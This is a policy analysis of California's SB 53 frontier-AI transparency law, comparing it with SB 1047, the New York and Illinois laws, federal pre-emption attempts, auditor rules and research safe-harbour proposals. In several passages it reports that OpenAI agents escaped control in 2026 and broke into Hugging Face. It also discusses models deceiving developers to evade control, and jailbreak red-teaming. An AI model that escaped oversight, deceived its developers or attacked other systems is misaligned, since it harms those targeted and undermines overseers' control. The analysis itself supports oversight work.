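After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three scholars to recommend principles for regulating frontier models. One, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a prominent critic of the bill. The others were Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who headed the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, had helped devise the marginal-risk method, and the group advised legislators to focus on marginal risk. Yoshua Bengio reviewed the draft.

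The group called its approach "trust but verify". It wanted developers, who know their models best, to manage the risks themselves, tell the public how they do it, and let outsiders check. The group drew partly on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which had studied the dangers of their products and hidden much of the evidence, though it did not claim that AI companies had the same motives. It also cited an index of how much large developers disclosed in 2024, on which they averaged 34% for training data, 31% for how they reduced risks and 15% for the effects of their models after release.

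A disclosure law could appeal to both coalitions. It would produce the evidence that open-AI groups had wanted before any restrictions, and it would impose a binding duty, which frontier-safety groups had wanted soon. But it would also postpone their dispute over whether the law should ever stop a developer from publishing a model.

The group found that developers of open-weight models disclosed more on average than developers of closed models, especially about how they built their models. It also warned that people often confuse openness with transparency. Because open developers cannot easily see who uses their models, it suggested that sites hosting models for download could publish regular reports on how those models are used. SB 53 does not require such reports.

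### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 was originally a smaller bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 1047 would also have created. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the group reported, Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, announced its transparency rules in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Legislators narrowed the rules in September to meet business groups' objections.

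The heaviest duties apply to developers that pass both the computing threshold and the revenue test. Each must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

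The framework must cover how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models used only inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days, along with the reasons for it. The law doesn't set a required level of safety, but a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Developers therefore have an incentive to promise little and keep their frameworks vague, unless public criticism makes that embarrassing.

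Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in the "system cards" that many already publish. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but reasonable mistakes made in good faith are exempt.

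Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using models internally, normally every three months. The July draft would have made these assessments public, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential. This is a real loss for outside researchers, since the OpenAI agents that escaped in 2026 were running inside the company.

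All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can submit reports too, but the office does not have to review them. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders will see only anonymised totals, which the office must send to legislators each year from 1 January 2027.

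The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analyzed a draft that counted any theft of a model's weights, and any loss of control that damaged property, as an incident. According to the committee's analysis of the September text (2025), both now count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

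The whistleblower rules protect employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's disclosure rules. This fills a gap the California group had identified, because releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy might otherwise break no law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company, and tell them each month what it has done in response.

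But the rules protect only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that the company had skipped its tests would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, so an outside tester hired to attack a model has no protection under it. Winshell criticised these late changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

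CalCompute is the only part of the law that offers AI researchers something. A consortium of 14 people must deliver a plan for a public cloud computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, by 1 January 2027. Four members come from universities and national laboratories, four are technical experts, and the others represent labour and public-interest groups. The law reserves no seat for open-source developers, although SB 1047 would have given them one on its Board of Frontier Models. The law creates the consortium only if legislators fund it, and building the cluster would take much more money.

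### What this means for an open model

The law makes no exception for open models, but an open developer could meet most of its duties. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing the weights requires the same report as launching a paid service. The duty to protect weights from theft covers only unreleased ones. *SB 53 FAQs*, an Effective Altruism Forum guide to the summer draft, said that developers would not be penalised for failing to report misuse they could not have known about. The final text keeps that protection, because the 15 days for reporting start when the developer discovers the incident.

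In the earlier SB 1047 example, A published a large model and B cheaply removed its safeguards. Suppose A also had enough revenue to come under SB 53's full duties, and a criminal used B's copy to attack a power grid. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked whether A had taken reasonable care before release. Under SB 53, A's liability would depend on whether it had published a framework, followed it and told the truth. If A had done all that, it would owe no penalty under this law, and B would have no duties under it.

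A might not even have to report the attack. The July draft included models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, but the final definition requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. It therefore appears to leave out attacks in which a human hacker directs the model step by step. That is one of the most plausible ways for a criminal to use a downloaded model, and the evidence that open models can help with it is stronger than the evidence that they can help with biological weapons. The change benefited open developers considerably, and it makes the law a weak source of evidence on marginal risk in hacking.

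The rule on marginal risk is stricter elsewhere. A developer can disregard the risk of a model giving out information only if similar information is already publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. It therefore cannot justify a new release by pointing out that last year's open model gives the same answers, which keeps the baseline from shifting as new models are released.

The main differences from the final text of SB 1047 are these.

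| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Developer decides, and publishes how it decides |
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care | Developer's own framework |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down the copies it controls | No requirement |
| Modified copies | Original developer's duties extend to many of them | No duty to control them |
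| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 left out nearly everything that Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had objected to in 2024, along with most of what the frontier-safety coalition had thought would prevent a disaster.

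### Who took a position

More than 50 organisations had registered support for the bill by September 2025, including frontier-safety groups, unions, children's advocates and Anthropic. In a joint letter urging Newsom to sign, Encode (2025) compared AI to social media, which politicians had failed to regulate before it harmed young people. The University of California, which might host CalCompute under the bill, also supported it.

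Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Creative Commons appear on neither list in the committee's analysis. They may have been content with the bill, busy elsewhere or unwilling to endorse a law on frontier models. The staff noted that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions after the late amendments. Their absence from the lists doesn't show support, but it is a marked change from the three organisations' letter about SB 1047, which Mozilla published a year earlier.

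Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They raised an old concern of open developers, asking that the bill take account of open-source models and not extend a developer's duties to models that unaffiliated people had substantially modified. They also complained that the revenue test excluded small companies with powerful models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. Removing that test would have put the full duties on any small open developer that passed the computing threshold, so the trade groups' interests differed from those of open developers.

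Some free-market critics of SB 1047 welcomed its successor. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* called it a better first step than the "heavy-handed" earlier bill. A year later, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, called mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. These endorsements show the law had support beyond those who feared catastrophe, but neither organisation represents open developers.

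### New York and Illinois

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the controversy over SB 1047, bills in California, New York and Michigan focused more on transparency and less on liability. Michigan's bill has not become law, but New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting transparency laws.

New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The original version was tougher, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and protection for contractors as well as employees who reported problems, according to the Californian committee's staff. Governor Hochul's amendments removed most of the differences from California's law. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists two that remain.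 New York's law has a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours in the bill as first passed, and lacks California's whistleblower provisions.

Illinois also requires published safety plans and incident reports, and adds yearly independent audits, while New York adds an oversight office. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center thinks the California, New York and Illinois laws look intentionally coordinated, and argues that together they bring American regulation closer to the EU's. Developers that prepare a framework for California can probably reuse most of it. The coordination does not extend to computing, since CalCompute is only for California, and it covers whistleblowers only partly.

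None of the three American laws puts open models in a separate category, whereas the EU does and exempts them from documentation. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to disclose as much as one that sells access. This is a modest burden for a large company, and smaller ones have only the lighter duties.

### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress came close to blocking SB 53. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called pre-emption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July, eight days before Wiener expanded SB 53.

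Frontier-safety groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute opposed the moratorium. So did Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who argued in the *New York Times* that ten years was far too long and proposed a federal transparency standard. The open-AI coalition was divided. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the R Street Institute had both joined Mozilla in a 2024 letter defending open models. The Center opposed the moratorium, but R Street's Adam Thierer had been among the first to propose it, and Andreessen Horowitz supported it. Companies that sell in every state had an interest in avoiding 50 sets of rules, whether their models were open or closed.

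Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, seeking to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill. That failed too, and the following month President Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws, which cannot repeal them. Six months later, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

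By then some people were suggesting that Congress adopt California's approach nationally, which also worried part of the frontier-safety coalition. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law has no systematic way to check whether developers comply, so the state would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group quoted Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". A federal version of SB 53 that overrode state law would keep the disclosure duties but might stop Illinois from requiring audits.

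The opposite worry is that a federal law without pre-emption would add a fourth set of rules. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute on Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework, that only a law that overrides the states would help consumers and industry. The next Congress may be less sympathetic to that view. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono expects its members to want heavier regulation than President Trump would accept, and expects his veto to push them towards a lighter bill.

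The three states have prepared for a federal law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that each lets developers satisfy some duties by meeting substantially equivalent federal standards. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept federal rules only if they are at least as strict as the state's own. These provisions would let a developer file one report instead of several, but would not stop Congress from abolishing the state laws.

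### The first year

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted the original bill. Wiener had an interest in saying so, but the committee's analyses support part of the claim. Under the July 2025 draft, a loss of control that damaged property counted as a reportable incident. So did a model's deception of its developer, without further evidence of catastrophic risk. The state would therefore have had a much better argument for requiring a report under that draft.

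The victim, Hugging Face, was a leading member of the open-AI coalition. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, now wants a disclosure rule that would go further than the law the frontier-safety coalition won.

In November the Carnegie Endowment published a longer assessment, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and notes that several risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented. It says California still has to settle how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. It also says the state should make sure it hears enough about serious incidents and build up its capacity to evaluate models.

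The assessment's contributors are sympathetic judges. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the assessment and the 2025 California Report, and Cuéllar, who had co-led the earlier group, worked on the assessment before joining Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has since joined OpenAI. This makes their criticism of incident reporting more convincing and their general approval somewhat less so. The first official totals of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, so it is hard to say how well developers have complied.

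Newsom has already proposed going further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for the state, rather than each company, to set baseline safety standards. The state would also expand incident reporting and could limit AI systems that design their own successors.

Another recommendation would have companies prepare ways to shut down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This could reopen the dispute over downloaded copies, unless legislators limit the duty to copies the developer controls, as they did in 2024.

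### Which duties are durable

| Duty | Support in writing from both coalitions | Enacted | Survived attempts to weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | Only for the general idea | California, New York, Illinois | So far |
| Transparency reports | Only for the general idea | California, New York | So far |
| Incident reports | Partly, since Delangue's call in 2026 | All three states | So far, but with a narrow definition in California |
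| Whistleblower protection | No joint endorsement of the measure | California | Narrowed before enactment, and missing from New York's final law |
| CalCompute | Yes | A plan, with no cluster yet | Revived after the veto of SB 1047 |

The "general idea" in the table refers mostly to the 2023 policy paper on the EU AI Act, in which EleutherAI, Hugging Face and their allies accepted basic duties for every foundation model. The paper supports making developers explain themselves, but it came two years before SB 53 and concerned a different law. It doesn't establish that these groups endorsed published plans for catastrophic risk, especially as Hugging Face's staff later doubted that developers could assess several such risks scientifically.

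CalCompute has the clearest joint support, since the sponsors of SB 1047 put it in their bill and the three open-AI organisations that criticised the rest of the bill applauded it. Agreement was easy partly because CalCompute benefits researchers and requires nothing of developers. Its weakness is funding, since a future legislature could end the project by declining to pay for it.

The disclosure duties, by contrast, have survived a moratorium proposal, a second attempt at pre-emption and an executive order, although New York and Illinois do not start enforcing theirs until 2027. They survived more because of state politicians, the frontier-safety coalition and the companies that already complied than because of any formal agreement with groups that advocate open AI. It is therefore unclear how many of those groups would defend the laws if Congress tries pre-emption again.

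### A transparency law that open developers opposed

The two coalitions do not always both accept transparency rules. California has another law with a similar name, the AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which deals mainly with identifying images and other material made by AI. In 2026 legislators were considering changes to it in a bill, SB 1000. GitHub, the code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, objected along with Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, a German company that publishes image-generating models.

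They objected to a rule requiring developers to revoke the licence of anyone who uses their system without meeting certain obligations. GitHub explained that open-source licences are designed to be perpetual and irrevocable, so that people can build on shared code without fear of losing the right to use it. A developer therefore could not revoke one on the state's instructions. The companies said the rule was also unnecessary, because the law directly covers anyone who modifies and deploys a system. They proposed copying a European code under which developers need only tell downstream users about good practice in the documentation.

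Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software, disagreed. In July 2026 it published a template letter for supporters to send to Senator Josh Becker, who was handling the bill. In the letter, the Conservancy accuses the companies of "purposely misunderstanding" open-source licensing to defeat a law they disliked. It argues that none of them releases a complete generative AI system under an open-source licence, and that the General Public License, a widely used licence with strict sharing rules, already deals with such conflicts. It cites section 7 of that licence's second version and section 12 of its third, which in effect bar anyone who cannot obey both the licence and another legal duty from distributing the software.

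The point about complete systems is a fair criticism of companies that call open weights open source. The practical objection remains, because weights can carry an irrevocable licence whether or not the rest of the system is open. The Apache licence, which many open models use, grants its copyright permission irrevocably. The General Public License clauses do not solve the problem either, because they require a distributor to stop distributing, which is the result the companies were warning about.

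On the other hand, the companies' argument about licences would also excuse them from a duty they might find inconvenient. Senator Becker could have kept the rule's purpose by requiring them to warn users and stop supplying new versions to anyone they knew was breaking it. Legislators were still considering SB 1000 when the Conservancy wrote in July. Revoking a licence would not delete copies already downloaded, but it would give the developer a legal claim against a company that kept using one.

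## Outside audits and access for independent researchers

SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans, but it doesn't require anyone outside a company to check whether the company follows its plan. Auditors and independent researchers could each do part of that work. An auditor is a body appointed to check a company's conduct, with a right to see internal records. An independent researcher tests the model itself, and needs only to be able to use it without fear of a lawsuit or a closed account.

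Auditors and independent researchers find different problems. Suppose a company promises to test whether each new model gives help with biological weapons. An auditor who reads the test records and interviews staff could discover that the company skipped the tests on one model. An independent researcher would never learn this, but might discover that a model that passed the tests still gives dangerous help.

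When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can run the model, retrain it and look inside it without asking anyone. Auditors gain much less, because weights do not show which warnings managers ignored or how a company uses its unreleased models. Advocates of open AI therefore stress access, while the frontier-safety coalition stresses audits because it worries more about what companies do before release.

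Legislators have sometimes confused outside audits with access for independent researchers. In July 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) argued for adding yearly audits to SB 53 by quoting the experts Governor Newsom had convened. Those experts had praised third-party evaluation because thousands of people with varied backgrounds and no contracts with developers are willing to test models. These advantages come from wide access, and a single firm that a developer hires once a year has none of them.

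### Audits in state bills

| Measure | What the auditor checks | Who audits | How the text protects independence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Compliance with the developer's duties under the bill | A third party, every year | State auditing standards | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Whether the developer follows its own safety plan, and whether the plan is clear enough to judge | A third party, every year from 2030 | Penalties for auditors who break the rules | Removed in September 2025 |
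| Illinois, SB 315 | Compliance with the duties on safety plans, transparency reports and truthful statements | A third party with frontier-safety expertise, every year from 2028 | No financial interest in either direction, and no fee that depends on the result | Enacted in July 2026 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The controls a company needs to comply with state law | Registered auditors, from 2029 | Rules on conflicts of interest, employment and fees | Enacted in September 2026, but audits are voluntary |

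An early version of SB 1047 would have given auditors much more power than any later measure. Under the June 2024 draft, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model, starting in 2028. That could have stopped some open releases, because an auditor might well have refused to certify a model whose safeguards anyone could remove. The final text instead required a yearly audit, with no need for an auditor to approve each release. The bill's sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, supported both versions. None of the four main requests that Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face made in August 2024 concerned audits.

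The committee argued for audits in SB 53 on the grounds that the public should not rely on developers to evaluate themselves. But people commenting on the experts' draft had warned that there were few qualified auditors, no agreed standards for evaluating models, and obstacles to accessing them. In response, the committee delayed the audit requirement until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. It argued that governments should encourage useful markets that do not develop on their own.

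Despite the delay, legislators removed the audit requirement in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal first among that month's changes "to address opposition concerns". Anthropic's letter of support was for the version without audits. The sponsors, including Encode Justice, kept supporting the bill, which suggests that they cared more about passing a disclosure law than about verifying the disclosures.

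### Illinois requires an audit

Less than a year later, Illinois legislators passed a law that included the requirement California had dropped. The Senate approved it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reported that OpenAI saw the three similar state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

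Under the Illinois General Assembly's final text, the auditor must decide whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The lead auditor signs the result. The auditor does not have to judge the quality of the safety plan, so a company that faithfully follows a weak plan should pass.

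The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require that they be read on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The law guarantees access to "materials" but does not specify whether that includes the model. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the law gives them no clear right to the full report. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General demand the full version.

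The audit also covers only one section of the law, and the duty to report safety incidents is in another. An auditor would probably examine incident reporting only as far as the company's own plan discusses incidents. This may be an oversight, since a federal law can substitute for the Illinois one only if it also requires audits of incident reporting.

These limits make the audit easier for an open developer to pass. A company that publishes weights would not fail because it cannot monitor its users, unless it had promised to monitor them. But the audit would show whether the company had run the tests it described before it published the weights.

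### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

Newsom signed two laws on auditing on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how it will recognise "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register, and from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an AI audit covered by the law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

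According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026), SB 813 originated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, and the January 2026 version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. On 24 August, legislators removed the commission and the provisions directing the state to write minimum standards, and added a clause clarifying that no developer has to hire an auditor. The software trade association BSA welcomed those changes but still considered a single-state framework premature. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a voluntary framework.

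SB 813 may still affect companies that never wanted an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, the text published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets a court treat an audit that met the recognised standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that can afford an audit therefore has some advantage in court over one that can't.

Under the independence rules, auditors may charge market rates, but their pay cannot depend on what they find, and the company under assessment cannot control their conclusions. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version is weaker and bars auditors from seeking or negotiating such a job only while they are working on the audit.

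Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor built on an eBay fortune, supported both bills, calling them a "thoughtful and durable framework". It does not fit neatly into either coalition. SB 813 requires the agency to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The bill does not guarantee open-source developers a place, although the agency may consult anyone it considers relevant.

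The laws could also have accidentally harmed independent research. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check, done on behalf of a third party, of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An academic who tests a chatbot for her own research would not be doing a covered audit, so she would not need to register. A broader definition would have required researchers like her to register before studying models.

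California will therefore regulate auditors without requiring developers to use them, while Illinois requires audits but has almost no rules on who may do them. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026), by two founders of an AI assurance company, points out that Illinois has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors, and concludes that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The founders have a business interest in creating one, but the timetable supports them, since Illinois developers will need auditors from January 2028, a year before California's register has to open. Virginia is further behind, and its legislators have asked a state commission to recommend how to license auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

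### The White House accord

The federal government has moved faster, but only by agreement with companies. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment follows a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September.

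The list matters because Nvidia and Meta have been two of the most important American publishers of open weights. Meta opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, so its promise to hire an auditor is some of the best evidence that large open-weight developers can accept audits. The promise is not much evidence of what the non-profits in the open-AI coalition think, but they are not hostile to auditing either. Mozilla, for example, has supported a project on open-source tools for auditors, led by the researcher Deborah Raji.

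The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can leave with no penalty beyond some embarrassment.

### The research safe harbour

Access has had a different history, mostly outside legislatures. People who test closed models for safety often have to do things the terms of service forbid, such as trying to bypass a model's safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues wrote that researchers feared account suspensions or legal action for doing or publishing such work. One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, had lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could reproduce scenes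 from films.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for a legal promise not to sue people who did good-faith research and followed the usual rules for disclosing security flaws, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts. The second promise is harder to keep, because a criminal can also claim to be a researcher. They suggested that companies could let universities or other independent bodies vet applicants, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

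More than 350 people signed an open letter to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Midjourney in support of the idea. Prominent signatories included Percy Liang, who runs a Stanford centre that studies foundation models, and Raji, then a Mozilla fellow. Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI co-wrote the paper. These names show that academics and advocates of openness supported the idea, but they are weaker evidence of support from the frontier-safety coalition.

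A second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), provides better evidence that people who disagreed about publishing weights could agree that outsiders should be able to test models and report what they find. Longpre again led the work. The 34 authors included Avijit Ghosh and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face and Nik Marda of Mozilla, but also Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had co-written the 2023 paper arguing against always open-sourcing highly capable models.

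The second proposal treats AI flaws much as the software industry treats security bugs. Researchers would use a standard form to record which system has the flaw and how to reproduce it. Companies would accept reports about many kinds of flaw, not just security holes, and would protect the people who sent them. Someone would also have to pass reports on to other developers, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Sharing reports matters a good deal for open models, because the original developer can correct its next release, but people running older copies will benefit only if they hear about the flaw.

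Some companies have made partial changes. After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its promise not to take legal action against security researchers so that it covered some research on model safety. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering invited researchers up to $15,000 for finding jailbreaks that worked across many topics. Such programmes find real flaws, but the company decides who takes part, and researchers who hope to be invited again have a reason to soften their criticism. A safe harbour would also protect researchers the company would not invite.

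American law offers independent researchers little help. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. But a study of whether a chatbot is biased may not count as security research, and the policy does not stop a company from suing. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office recommended against it, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms.

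Newsom's experts recommended protecting outside testers in much the way companies already protect security researchers, but SB 53 includes no such protection. Under Illinois's law, letting outsiders use a model mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a company can share an unreleased model with them without first publishing a transparency report. The law does not require companies to give outsiders this access.

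### Outside evaluation under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to an official safe harbour. Its safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, deals with outsiders in two ways.

Before releasing a model, a developer must normally have qualified independent evaluators test it. The developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one already tested this way, or if a proper search found no suitable evaluators. The second exception is a sensible response to the shortage of evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to end the shortage.

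Under the Code, a developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, after release, to its most capable version and to versions with few safeguards. It promises not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, they must not misuse people's data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure policy, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The Code lists publishing the weights as one way to provide access.

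This is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, with three important limits. The company writes the criteria for choosing evaluators, though it must publish them. The protection concerns systemic risks, so it does little for someone studying copyright or everyday bias. It also binds only companies that sign, and Meta refused. Under the Act itself, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model, but this does not give researchers a right to do so.

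### Whether audits favour large companies

An audit costs roughly the same for a large company as for a huge one. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of revenue from a company that earned $500 million and 0.002% from one that earned $100 billion. A small open developer might not be able to afford one.

Illinois spares small developers the cost of audits by requiring them only of companies that pass both the computing threshold and the $500 million revenue test. EleutherAI will not have to pay for an audit, and Meta can easily afford one. Cost is a stronger objection to voluntary schemes, because if customers, insurers and courts come to expect audits, small developers will feel pressure to buy them even though no law requires it. An open developer could respond that anyone can test its model, but that would only partly substitute for a signed report.

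### Whether auditors can stay independent

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose another the following year. The fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The Transparency Coalition, which favours audits, cites Arthur Andersen as proof that auditors have reputations to protect. But Andersen, an accounting firm, approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out, so the fear of losing its reputation did not keep it honest.

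The shortage of experts makes this worse. Malackowski and Malackowski note that accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but lack experience with frontier models, while many specialist laboratories with that experience also have research relationships with developers. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the work used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack.

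That does not mean METR softened its findings, but it is unclear whether a group that accepted such help would have a "financial interest" in OpenAI under the Illinois law, because the law does not define the term. A strict reading would disqualify some of the few people able to do the work, while a loose one would allow close ties between auditors and the companies they check. A state could avoid much of the problem by funding audits through a levy on large developers and choosing the auditors itself, but none of the enacted laws does this.

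Open weights make independent testing easier, because researchers who can download a model can test it without the developer's funding or cooperation. They may still need a lot of computing power, which is one reason CalCompute would be useful if California ever built it.

### Whether anyone can audit modified copies

Audits depend on having a company to examine. But once a developer has published its weights, thousands of people may alter them, and most will have no safety plan, no records and no legal duty to keep any. Illinois's auditors will check the original developer but not someone who spends a few thousand dollars removing the model's safeguards.

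This objection is a good reason not to treat an audit as proof that an open model is safe. Auditing the developer is still useful, because the developer's most important decision is whether to publish the model at all. An auditor can check whether the company tested the model with its safeguards removed and whether managers took the results seriously.

Independent researchers are better placed to study the copies. They can download popular ones, test them, and tell the hosting site or the public what they find. But they could not have discovered from published weights that OpenAI's agents were misbehaving inside the company. A law that provided only for outside audits, or only for researcher access, would miss a large part of the problem.

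### Which of the two has lasted

Audits have come further in law, since Illinois now requires them. But the first Illinois audits are at least a year away, no other state requires them, and a federal law overriding state laws could cancel them before they begin. The frontier-safety coalition has supported audits in writing, as have several companies that publish weights, through the accord. The leading open-AI non-profits have not jointly endorsed the Illinois mandate, so audits do not yet count as a durable position.

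Access for researchers has broader written support, since people from Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Centre for the Governance of AI put their names to the same proposal in 2025. But no American state or federal law grants a research safe harbour, and the EU's version depends on companies choosing to sign. Access through published weights is more secure in that companies cannot revoke it, but it covers only models they have chosen to release.

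## The 2026 dispute over restricting Chinese open-weight models

A developer cannot take back published weights, but a government can penalise people for using them. In July 2026 the Trump administration seemed ready to do this to users of Chinese models. Beijing-based Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models, cost much less to use and was free to download. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived attempts inside the administration to restrict such models.

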